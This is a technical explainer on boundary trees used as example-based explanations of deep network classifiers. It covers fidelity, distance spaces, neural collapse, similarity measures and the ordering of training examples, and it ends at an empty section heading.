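# Boundary trees as nearest-neighbour explanations of deep network classifiers, and their limits

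## Boundary trees and what they are asked to explain

A boundary tree is a small tree whose nodes are labelled training examples and whose edges each join two examples of different classes. Mathy, Derbinsky and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Boundary Forest Algorithm for Online Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* as a quick way to classify new data by comparing them with stored data. Two years later, researchers began to build boundary trees on the outputs of trained neural networks and to offer the examples along a new input's path through the tree as an explanation of the network's decision. Anyone can look at four or five labelled pictures, whereas nobody can read the thousands or millions of learned numbers that a deep network uses to reach its answer. It is harder to tell whether the pictures explain the network, and the answer depends on details of how the tree grows.

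### The network and its decision boundary

A neural network classifier passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer uses the previous list of numbers to compute a new one, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. For example, in *Learning Deep Nearest Neighbor Representations Using Differentiable Boundary Trees* (2017), Zoran, Lakshminarayanan and Blundell trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network turns the 784 pixel values of an image into 400 numbers, then another 400, then 20. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for. Training adjusts the layers until the last one produces numbers that are useful for classification.

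The final layer of a classifier usually produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities are the softmax output, and the largest one gives the predicted class.

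The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes because two classes tie for the largest probability. For a 784-pixel image, the boundary lies in 784-dimensional space, so nobody can draw it. Pairs of examples, one from each side, are about the closest substitute for a drawing.

### From nearest neighbours to a tree

Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new input, the query, the label of the closest training example, without using a network. Adikari and Draper (2018), in *Efficient learning of neighbor representations for boundary trees and forests*, note that an advantage of the method is that it can return similar cases along with its answer. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment might want to see the records of earlier patients with the same symptoms. However, the method can use a lot of memory and time. Flores-Velazco and Mount (2021), in *Boundary-Sensitive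 Approach for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, observe that the standard approach stores all or a large part of the training set, and that the time to answer a query depends on how much it stores.

One remedy is to discard most of the examples. Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule of 1968 goes through the training examples and keeps one only if the examples kept so far misclassify it. It then repeats this on the rejected examples until a full pass adds none. The kept examples form a consistent subset, meaning that each training example's nearest neighbour in the subset has the same class as that example. Flores-Velazco and Mount (2019), in *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics*, describe this as the first algorithm for finding such subsets, but note that its running time can grow with the cube of the number of examples and that the subset depends on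 the order in which it processes them. Later variants, including the one Angiulli (2007) proposed in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, do not depend on the order. Consistency covers only the training examples, so the subset and the full set can still give a new query different labels.

Mathy and colleagues took over the rule of keeping only what the store misclassifies, and arranged the kept examples in a tree so that a query need meet only some of them. To classify a query, the algorithm runs as follows:

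1. Start at the root.
2. Measure the distance from the query to the current node and to each of the current node's children.
3. If a child is closest, move to that child and go back to step 2.
4. If the current node is closest, stop. This is the final node, and its label is the tree's prediction.

Training uses the same search. The first example becomes the root. For each later example, the algorithm searches the tree and compares the example's label with that of the final node. It adds the example as a child of that node if the labels differ and discards it otherwise. The distance can be any function that takes two examples and returns a number, though the 2015 experiments all used straight-line distance. The published version caps the number of children per node, which keeps the search fast on large datasets.

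The tree's defining property is that every edge joins examples of two different classes. This holds because the algorithm adds an example under a final node only when their labels differ, and no other step creates an edge or changes a label. With only two classes, the labels must therefore alternate with depth, so if the root is an A, all its children are Bs and all its grandchildren are As.

The boundary an edge crosses depends on which labels the tree uses. With the true labels, an edge joins two examples from different classes, but a network that misclassifies one of them may put both on the same side of its boundary. If the builder relabels the examples with the network's predictions, each edge crosses the network's boundary. In either case, the edge can be long, joining two examples that both lie far from the boundary, and it then gives little information about where between them the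 class changes.

Unlike Hart's rule, the tree checks a new example against the final node of a search, which may not be the closest stored example, and it makes only one pass through the data. It therefore loses the guarantee of consistency. It has a much weaker property, which Mathy and colleagues call immediate one-shot learning. When the tree is queried with an example it has just stored, the search retraces its route to the parent, finds the new child at distance zero, and returns the right label. Later additions can divert that route, but training error after one pass stayed below 1 per cent on every dataset Mathy and colleagues tried.

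Boundary trees were designed for speed. On MNIST, a forest of fifty trees classified the test images in 23.9 seconds with an error rate of 2.24 per cent, while an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search took 2,900 seconds and had an error rate of 3.08 per cent. The forest combines its trees' answers by giving more weight to those whose final nodes are closer to the test image. A single tree is the natural choice for explanation, because fifty trees would produce fifty separate paths.

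### A tree of four points

A tree built by hand from four training examples in the plane shows how the method works. The examples arrive in this order: (0,0) of class A, (4,0) of class B, (3,4) of class A and (0,3) of class B.

| Training example | Distances measured | Final node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), A | none | none | becomes the root |
| (4,0), B | 4 to (0,0) | (0,0), A | labels differ: child of (0,0) |
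| (3,4), A | 5 to (0,0); √17 ≈ 4.12 to (4,0) | (4,0), B | labels differ: child of (4,0) |
| (0,3), B | 3 to (0,0); 5 to (4,0) | (0,0), A | labels differ: child of (0,0) |

The finished tree has (0,0) at the root, with (4,0) and (0,3) as its children, and (3,4) as a child of (4,0). All three edges join an A to a B. When the fourth example arrives, the search stays at the root, so the algorithm never measures the distance from that example to (3,4).

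The tree can now be used to classify the query (1,3), which is √10 (about 3.16) from the root, √18 (about 4.24) from (4,0) and 1 from (0,3). The search moves to (0,3) and stops there because that node has no children. The prediction is B, and the path is (0,0), then (0,3).

The algorithm kept all four examples because the tree was wrong at each one when it arrived. It would discard a fifth training example at (1,0) with class A. That example lies 1 from the root, 3 from (4,0) and about 3.16 from (0,3), so the search stops at the root, which already has the right label. With a large training set, the algorithm discards most examples, and those it keeps tend to lie near the boundaries between classes.

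### From fast classifier to explanation

The same construction works if the two coordinates in the example are numbers that a trained network computes from a picture. A builder runs the network on each training image, records its output or its representation at some layer, and grows the tree on those lists of numbers instead of on the pixels. The network turns a new image into a list of the same kind, and the search places that list in the tree. The user sees the original images stored at the nodes along the path. For the query at (1,3), the user would see a picture labelled A, then one labelled B that is closer to the query.

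Zoran and colleagues replaced pixels with a network's representation, chiefly to get better and smaller trees, and remarked that the results were easy to interpret. In *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) made explanation the purpose. They built their EB-tree on the softmax outputs of a trained classifier and presented the path through the tree as the reason for a prediction. They argue that a path is more informative than a single similar example because it includes examples from both sides of the boundary, so the user can see why the classifier assigned an image near the boundary to one class and not the neighbouring one.

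Explanations of this sort belong to a larger family that the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) calls *natural example-based* methods. These methods take their examples directly from the training data rather than generating them, so the user always sees a real image, though not necessarily a relevant one.

A boundary tree built in this way is also a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a trained one. It is a post hoc explanation because it is built after the network is trained. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list surrogates and examples among the common forms of post hoc explanation, and warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. A boundary tree is an unusual surrogate because it needs the network to process every query up to the chosen layer, so it imitates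 only the stages after that layer.

### Copying the network and showing why it decided

Readers can easily confuse two questions about such a tree: whether it gives the same answer as the network on the same input, and whether the path shows why the network gave that answer.

Two decades before the first boundary tree, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* defined accuracy and fidelity for ordinary decision trees that copy a network, testing one or more features at each branch. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the tree and the network give the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Comparing the two models' outputs in this way is still a common method of judging surrogates, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

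Even when a tree's accuracy and its agreement with the network are both high, the tree can be right on examples where the network is wrong. On one of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on), the network was right on 90.6 per cent of test examples and the tree on 87.6 per cent, and they agreed on 85.7 per cent. The task has two classes, so exactly one of the two is right on each of the 14.3 per cent of examples where they disagree. Since the network is ahead by 3.0 points overall, it alone must be right on 8.65 per cent of examples and the tree alone on 5.65 per cent, or about one in eighteen. Those cases where only the tree is right help someone who wants good predictions, but someone who wants to understand the network has to count them as failures of the tree.

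High fidelity also does not show that a surrogate has captured what made the network worth training. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict quantities instead of classes. Several surrogates followed their networks closely but predicted worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

A fidelity score also covers only the inputs tested. Vidal and Ferry distinguish agreement on a finite set of points from agreement over the whole input space, with intermediate options such as agreement on plausible inputs only. Agreement over the whole space can be very hard to prove. For example, deciding whether a single decision tree and an ensemble of trees agree everywhere is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

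Even if a boundary tree agreed with its network everywhere, it would leave open why the network gives those answers. A standard network classifies an image by running its pixels through its layers, without looking up any training examples. The tree's path is a comparison that someone else makes afterwards, and more than one comparison can fit the same answer. For example, if the four points are presented in the order (0,3), (0,0), (4,0), (3,4), the root becomes (0,3), with (0,0) and (3,4) as its children and (4,0) as a child of (0,0). The query (1,3) is 1 from the new root, about 3.16 from (0,0) and about 2.24 from (3,4), so the search stops at the root and predicts B, as before. But the path now has only one example and no longer includes the contrasting A example from the first tree's path. Both trees store the same four examples and give this query the same label, and nothing in the network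 gives a reason to prefer one path over the other.

Experiments provide evidence of the same gap in much larger models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one language model can stand in for another. The researchers gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly the models in each pair leaned towards yes. They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models. For the median pair, one model's leanings accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but the corresponding figure for the effects of the deletions was only about 45 per cent. Some of that difference arises because the first figure includes easy agreement on the answers. The difference shrinks among questions that share a true answer, and it reverses on questions that both models answer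 correctly.

The percentages describe language models and should not be applied to boundary trees, but the procedure is worth borrowing because it tests why a network chose a label, which label-matching cannot do. If a path suggests that the network labelled an image "bird" because of a long tail, someone can paint out the tail and see whether the label changes.

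## Choosing the space in which distances are measured

The builder of a boundary tree must first decide whether to measure distances between raw inputs, the network's representations at a hidden layer, or its softmax outputs. The choice affects how often the tree agrees with the network and how much a user can learn from the pictures on a path, and improving one often worsens the other.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that pointing to a similar case explains a prediction only if the measure of similarity is meaningful, and that default measures such as straight-line distance typically are not. A meaningful measure has to give more weight to the features that matter, and may have to vary one feature's weight with the value of another. But if the measure is so complicated that a user cannot see why two cases count as similar, the user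 is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

### Raw inputs

Straight-line distance squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. Every feature counts equally, which is a problem when only a few carry information about the class. Suppose examples have 100 features, one of which is always 0 in class A and 1 in class B. That feature adds 1 to the squared distance between an A and a B, and nothing to the squared distance between two As. If the other 99 features are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, each adds 1/6 on average, with a variance of 7/180. Together they add about 16.5, with a standard deviation of about 2. This random variation is twice the 1 added by the informative feature, so many examples of the wrong class will be closer than examples of the right one.

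Mathy and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their forest of fifty boundary trees with a random forest, which combines the votes of ordinary decision trees. Decision trees test individual features, so they can ignore uninformative ones.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Boundary forest error (%) | Random forest error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 180 | 3 | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| protein | 357 | 3 | 44.2 | 32.8 |
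| seismic | 50 | 3 | 40.6 | 23.7 |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| mnist | 784 | 10 | 2.24 | 3.2 |

The random forest has a much lower error on the first three datasets, which Mathy and colleagues attribute to its ability to find informative subsets of features. On dna and protein the problem is clearly the distance rather than the tree, because an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search did even worse than the boundary forest (25.0 and 52.7 per cent error). On seismic the exhaustive search did better, with an error of 34.6 per cent, so the boundary forest itself lost some accuracy there. The boundary forest's lead on the other datasets is less secure than it looks, because with 100 trees and a more usual number of features per branch, the random forest's error on letter fell to 5.4 per cent, level with the boundary forest's.

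A better description of the input can reduce the error a lot. Mathy and colleagues mention in a footnote that their MNIST error fell to 1.1 per cent when they replaced raw pixels with a simple HOG metric, which compares the directions of edges in different parts of the image.

For a single tree, raw pixels are worse still. Zoran and colleagues built one on all 60,000 MNIST training images. It stored 8,536 of them, about one in seven, and misclassified 11.01 per cent of the test images. Their exhaustive search on the same pixels had an error of 5.0 per cent. (Mathy and colleagues reported 3.08 per cent for that method, and Zoran and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

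A more basic problem with using raw inputs to explain a network is that the distances between them don't depend on the network. Even if the builder relabels the examples with the network's predictions, which of two pictures is closer to a new one will be the same for any network, including an untrained one.

### A hidden layer

Zoran and colleagues also trained a network of similar design directly on the digit labels and built a tree on its representation. The tree's error halved to 5.5 per cent, and its size shrank to 2,906 nodes. Training a classifier tends to pull examples of the same class together, so the growing tree makes fewer mistakes and stores fewer examples. The network itself had an error of 2.4 per cent.

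These accuracy figures also put limits on the tree's fidelity to the network. The two must disagree on at least 3.1 per cent of the test images, the difference between their error rates. They can disagree on at most 7.9 per cent, which would happen if they never erred on the same image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zoran and colleagues used the layer just before the softmax of a pre-trained network. They presented only 100 images to the tree, which kept 22. Its error was 13.06 per cent, against 9 per cent for the network, which is a good result for so few images.

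Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the tree rather than the layer. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) classified each test image by a vote of its 30 nearest training examples, measuring distances in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Agreement between the vote and the network rose during training and was higher for deeper networks, approaching 100 per cent for the deepest. The comparison with Zoran and colleagues is loose, since their MNIST network was small, but it suggests that the last hidden layer can hold nearly everything needed to reproduce the network's decision.

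The agreement also depended on how well the network generalised to new data. When Cohen and colleagues made a network overfit by training it on part of the data without the usual safeguards, the neighbours' votes on test images matched the network's outputs less closely.

Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, worked out what makes a representation good for nearest-neighbour methods. For two classes, they proved that the error of a vote among k neighbours exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve by no more than the sum of three terms, up to constant factors:

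1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + ℓ^(1/4)

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. A function applied to the representation estimates the true class probabilities, with mean squared error ℓ, and L limits how steeply that function can change between nearby points. Rimanic and colleagues call a representation *safe* if it keeps the information needed to predict the class, and *smooth* if that information is easy to recover. Both properties mattered in tests with 30 representations on six datasets. The number of dimensions explained much less. On Yelp reviews, representations with the same number of dimensions gave very different accuracies.

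One of their examples, a representation that replaces each input with its most probable class, shows a limit of this theory for explanation. The representation is perfectly safe, because the original input would not allow any better classification, but it discards everything else about the input. Two pictures of cats would be at distance zero however little they resembled each other, and a search for the most similar cat would return an arbitrary one.

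### The softmax output

The softmax output comes close to that extreme. Wu and colleagues used it for their EB-tree, with straight-line distance, and reported fidelity above 99.5 per cent. Using the softmax output also requires no access to the network's internals, which people using somebody else's model may not have. But the geometry of this space makes high fidelity easy to achieve.

Write p for the list of probabilities that the network gives an input, and e_i for the list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, the possible outputs form a triangle and e_1, e_2 and e_3 are its corners. A corner represents complete confidence in one class. The squared distance from p to corner i is

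|p − e_i|² = (p_i − 1)² + (the sum of p_j² over all other classes j) = |p|² + 1 − 2p_i

where |p|² is the sum of all the squared probabilities. The terms |p|² and 1 are the same for every corner, so only −2p_i distinguishes them. The nearest corner is therefore always the one with the largest p_i, which is the class the network predicts.

Ten fully confident examples, one per class, would therefore be enough to copy a ten-class network exactly. (Softmax probabilities never quite reach 1, but confident examples come very close.) The tree must be flat, with one example at the root and the other nine as its children, so that the search compares the query with all ten. Because the corners are all equally far apart, such a tree forms if the search stays at the current node whenever distances tie. Mathy and colleagues break ties at random, which could instead produce a chain with class 1 at the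 root, class 2 below it and class 3 below that. A query at (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) is closer to corner 1 than to corner 2, so the search would stop at the root and never reach class 3, the right answer.

In the flat tree, the builder could replace any of the ten pictures with another confident example of the same class, such as a 7 with a crossbar for a 7 without one, and no prediction would change. The network computes p before the search begins, and the tree only finds the largest number in it. The tree therefore has perfect fidelity, but readers can learn nothing from its pictures about how the network processed the query.

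High fidelity is easy in this space, but it is not automatic. Suppose a three-class network gives a query the probabilities (0.48, 0.45, 0.07), and so predicts class 1. The tree holds two examples: (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) of class 1 and (0.40, 0.58, 0.02) of class 2. The distances are

- to the class 1 example: √(0.49² + 0.43² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.65
- to the class 2 example: √(0.08² + 0.13² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.16

so the tree predicts class 2. A tree like this arises whenever these two examples happen to arrive first.

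The error occurs because the tree and the network change class in different places. Along the straight line from the class 1 example to the class 2 example, the tree's prediction changes halfway, at (0.685, 0.30, 0.015), where the network still gives class 1 a much higher probability than class 2. The network's prediction changes about 84 per cent of the way along, where the first two probabilities are equal, so the tree gives the wrong class for every point in between.

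Using stored examples that the network classifies more confidently would fix this, as would using a better-matched pair. If the class 1 example were (0.58, 0.40, 0.02), the mirror image of the class 2 example, the query would be only 0.12 from it and the tree would agree with the network. For any such mirror-image pair, the points equidistant from both examples are exactly those where the two classes have equal probability. Examples near the boundary make a path informative, but they need well-matched examples on the other side.

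### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer might seem a reasonable compromise between pixels and probabilities. In a network that has trained for a long time, however, it can come to resemble the corners of softmax space. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept going well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four changes in the last hidden layer, which they named neural collapse:

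- Training examples of the same class gather ever more tightly around their class mean, the average representation for that class.
- The class means spread out until they are equally far from the overall mean and the angle between any two of them is the same.
- The weights that the final layer uses to score each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

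The last change follows from the others by nearly the same algebra as for the corners. If h is the query's representation and m_i is the mean of class i, both measured from the overall mean, then |h − m_i|² = |h|² + |m_i|² − 2h·m_i, where h·m_i is the sum of the products of matching entries. All the means have the same length, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest h·m_i. Since the weights line up with the means, that class also gets the network's highest score. Papyan and colleagues found that disagreement between the network and the nearest-mean rule on test images tended to zero as training continued.

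In a fully collapsed network, then, the stored examples of a class would lie at almost the same point, so one training example per class would again be enough, and it would hardly matter which one the builder picked.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set, so a new input may fall outside the tight clusters that training examples form. This is a problem for a boundary tree, which compares new inputs with stored training examples. A query some distance outside a tight cluster is almost equally far from all its members, so tiny differences in distance decide which of them appears on the path.

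Those differences may still carry information about individual cases. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels alone. The representations collapsed into five clusters as expected, but each cluster kept a finer structure at a very small scale. The researchers split each cluster in two without looking at the original labels, and this recovered the ten classes well enough to train a simple classifier that was right on 93 per cent of test images. However, Hui and colleagues found in their experiments that networks with more collapse had last-layer features that were less useful for a different task.

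How much of this applies varies enormously between networks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues found a ratio of within-class to between-class variation of around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard length of training on two image datasets and two text datasets. However, *MahaVar* (2026) reports that many types of network show a trend towards collapse well before it is complete.

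A builder can therefore measure how tightly examples cluster within their classes. Hui and colleagues divide the average squared distance of training examples from their own class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. A result of 0.0001 means that a typical example lies about a hundredth as far from its class mean as the class means lie from the overall mean. In that case, the builder should not give much weight to which example of a class is nearest.

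### Moving back through the layers

If the last layer has discarded too much, the builder can use an earlier one, though this reduces fidelity somewhat. Cohen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the neighbours' vote rises gradually from layer to layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, examined the same process for individual inputs. They took a vote among the 30 nearest training examples at each layer, from the raw input to the softmax. They defined the prediction depth as the earliest layer from which the vote always matched the network's final answer.

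Images that are typical of their class often have a small prediction depth, and for some of them even the vote on raw pixels is right. Predictions for mislabelled or confusing images may not settle until the softmax. Predictions that settle early are more likely to be correct and to stay the same when the network is retrained on a different part of the data.

A tree built on a middle layer will therefore tend to agree with the network on easy inputs and disagree with it on hard ones, where users most want an explanation. Its average fidelity can still be fairly high if most test inputs are easy. The tree may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the network, but these disagreements still lower its fidelity. Baldock and colleagues found that, for one kind of difficult input, predictions from a single middle layer were much more accurate than those of the full network.

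Moving back one layer may not be enough to avoid collapse, since Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence of some form of it in earlier layers too.

### Which measures pick sensible examples

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, tested measures of similarity directly, by asking which training example each one picks as most similar to a new input. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and set three minimum requirements:

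- **Model randomisation.** The measure should rank the training examples differently for a trained network and for one with random weights. If the two rankings are much alike, the measure is ignoring the network.
- **Identical class.** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the new input.
- **Identical subclass.** The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a network on those. The most similar example should come from the same original class as the new input, even though the network never saw the original labels.

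The table gives average success rates for some of the measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
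| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

For straight-line distance, moving from raw inputs to the last hidden layer raises the identical-class score from 0.615 to 0.880 but leaves the identical-subclass score unchanged. The network has learned to separate the classes, but the nearest example is no more likely to belong to the same subclass. Including the earlier layers improves the subclass score, but the measures that include them failed the randomisation test because, on some datasets, they ranked the examples in much the same way for a random network. The subclass scores vary widely between datasets and models, with standard deviations mostly around 0.2, so small differences between them mean little.

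The best results came from measuring distances between gradients. The gradient for an example lists how a small change to each of the network's weights (its learned numbers) would affect the loss on that example, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Two examples have similar gradients if training on them would move the weights in similar directions.

Hanawa and colleagues explain the near-perfect class score using logistic regression, a model with a single layer. In this model, the cosine of the gradients equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of their residuals. An example's residual is its softmax output minus the corner for its label, or p − e_i in the notation used earlier. The cosine of two examples' residuals can be negative only when their labels differ. The measure therefore includes the label, which makes the class test much easier to pass. For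 a new input, the label is the network's own prediction, so a tree using this measure would start its search with the prediction it is supposed to produce.

The residuals are also the closest thing to a test of softmax space. Used alone, they did about as well as chance at finding the right subclass. This agrees with the geometry, because the output can identify the class but contains very little information about what kind of example it is.

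Plain dot products, which multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results, did badly, scoring 0.579 for class and 0.284 for subclass on the last hidden layer. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a prediction, scored 0.372 and 0.309. Both measures give a similarity value that grows with the magnitude of the training example's vector. The researchers traced the failures of such measures to a few examples with exceptionally large vectors, which were rated most similar to inputs of every class. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing out the magnitudes.

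Hanawa and colleagues searched the training set exhaustively, so their scores describe the measures and not any tree. Passing their tests also doesn't establish that the network processes two inputs in the same way. Two more recent measures are meant to assess this more directly. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) calculates the share of hidden neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for both inputs. If two inputs to a network of 1,000 hidden neurons differ in the state of 50, their similarity is 0.95. This measure relies on the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, which means they apply the same linear formula as long as the same neurons are on. Two inputs with closely matching patterns therefore go through nearly the same calculation, even if their final probabilities differ.

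*NObSP* (2026) instead breaks each input's score for the predicted class into a list of contributions and compares two inputs by the cosine between their lists. Two inputs then count as similar if the network reached their scores in a similar way. This comparison needs no true labels, so it works for new inputs.

A boundary tree could use either measure, since the search can treat 1 minus the similarity as a distance. To run the subclass test on the finished tree, the builder could merge some classes, retrain the network and check how often the final node comes from the query's original class. Unlike fidelity, this score cannot be perfect just because the predicted class is easy to read from the output.

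## Choosing and ordering the training examples

The order of the training examples affects both the size of a boundary tree and which pictures it contains. The algorithm goes through the examples once and never removes a stored example or returns to a discarded one, so a poor early example can keep out a better one that comes later. Zoran and colleagues remark that the order can significantly affect a tree's performance, though less so as the representation improves. The EB-tree of Wu and colleagues is largely an attempt to control the order by presenting the examples nearest the network's decision boundary first.

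### What random order does

In a two-class example, the network gives class 1 probability p and predicts class 1 whenever p is above 0.5. The softmax output is (p, 1 − p). The distance between two outputs is √2 times the difference between their values of p, so the closer of two examples is the one whose p differs less. Four training examples have p equal to 0.95, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40. The first three belong to class 1 and the last to class 2.

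| Order of arrival | Stored examples | Value of p where the tree's prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.58, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.675 |
| 0.58, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.58 and 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the upper row, the example at 0.95 becomes the root. The example at 0.58 has the same label as the root, so the algorithm discards it. The example at 0.40 has a different label and becomes a child of the root. The tree's prediction changes halfway between 0.95 and 0.40, at 0.675, so the tree gives the wrong class to every input with p between 0.5 and 0.675, including the discarded example. The lower row presents the same examples in order of distance from the boundary, nearest first. The tree again stores two examples, but its prediction changes almost exactly where the network's does, and the edge between the two examples is a third as long.

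A real training set has many more examples, and the first tree would misclassify a later one at 0.60 and add it as a third node. Random order therefore tends to produce trees in which later examples correct earlier mistakes but add extra nodes. Most of these corrections lie near the boundary, because that is where a roughly correct tree still makes mistakes. But the earliest examples are added before the tree has learned anything, and they stay at the top, where every path begins.

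Long edges also make the explanation worse. If a parent and child differ in many ways, a user cannot easily tell which difference matters to the network. Wu and colleagues show samples from both kinds of tree, and the pairs from the random-order tree look less alike.

A forest can hide the effect of order. Mathy and colleagues compared their usual forest, whose trees see nearly all the data in the same order, with one that reshuffles the data for each tree. Using a common order raised the error rate by less than 10 per cent in relative terms. Both forests combine fifty trees with different roots, so the result gives little idea of how much a single tree varies with order.

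### Measuring the distance to the boundary

To sort the examples, Wu and colleagues need to know how far each one lies from the boundary. They fit a one-against-all separator for each class, which is a flat surface meant to have that class on one side and all the others on the other. The surface consists of the points x where

w · x + b = 0

Here x is a softmax output, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The label y is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for the rest, and the method requires y(w · x + b) to be at least 1 for every example. The gap between the two sides is 2/|w|, so the separator with the smallest |w| has the widest gap, or maximum margin. Support vector machines use the same principle. An example's distance from its class's separator is |w · x + b|/|w|, and Wu and colleagues sort the examples by this distance, smallest first.

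In softmax space, though, the builder already knows where the network's boundary is, because it consists of ties for the highest probability. The distance to such a tie has a simple formula. Let p₁ be an example's highest probability and p₂ its second highest. The closest point where they are equal replaces both with their average, which moves each by (p₁ − p₂)/2. The distance is therefore

√(2 × ((p₁ − p₂)/2)²) = (p₁ − p₂)/√2

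The new point is a valid softmax output because its probabilities still add up to one. It is on the boundary because the average of the top two probabilities is at least as high as any other probability. Points where the top class ties with a lower-ranked class k are no closer, since they are at least (p₁ − pₖ)/√2 away. For an output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the nearest boundary point is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), at a distance of 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21.

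The same result follows from the general formula in *DeepFool* (2015) for classifiers whose scores are linear functions of their input. The distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. If the scores are the probabilities, the difference between any two classes' weight vectors has length √2.

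So a builder can sort the examples with one subtraction each, and the fitted separator seems to add little. With three or more classes, there may be no separator to fit. Suppose two training examples have outputs (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.01, 0.50), so the network predicts class 2 for one and class 3 for the other. The point halfway between them is (0.49, 0.255, 0.255), which belongs to class 1. If a third training example has that output, no flat surface can separate class 1 from the rest, because any flat surface with the first two examples on one side has the halfway point on that side too. Wu and colleagues assume that the classes are linearly separable and do not describe a version that allows some examples to fall on the wrong side.

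Using a separator can also put the examples in the wrong order. The outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) lie 0.15 and 0.28 from the network's boundary. If the separator for class 1 is the surface where the probability of class 1 equals 0.5, both outputs are equally far from the separator. Wu and colleagues do not compare the fitted separator with the exact distance, so there is no evidence that the separator has a compensating advantage.

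Neither version measures distance in the network's hidden layers. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) explains that softmax probabilities saturate quickly away from the boundary, losing information about how difficult an example is. With two classes, a score gap of 5 puts an example 0.698 from the boundary in softmax space, and a gap of 10 puts it at 0.707, which is almost the maximum. Saturation does little harm to the sorting, because with two classes it doesn't change the order of the examples, and the confident examples come last, when the algorithm discards most of them.

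With more classes, the differences can be large. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) derives limits for an image classifier whose representations lie 5 units from the boundary on average. An example within 0.42 units of the boundary cannot have a top probability above 60 per cent, and one at least 3 units away must have a top probability of at least 60 per cent. Under these limits, an example with a top probability of 60 per cent could lie anywhere from 0.42 to about 3 units away.

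A builder who prefers the last hidden layer can still avoid fitting a separator by applying the *DeepFool* formula to the weights of the network's final layer. But as *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* also points out, the nearest boundary may be with a class other than the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up scores 1 below the top class and the difference between their weight vectors has length 1, the boundary between them is 1 unit away. If a third class scores 1.5 below the top class but the difference between their weight vectors has length 3, its boundary with the top class is only 0.5 units away.

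### Boundary stitching

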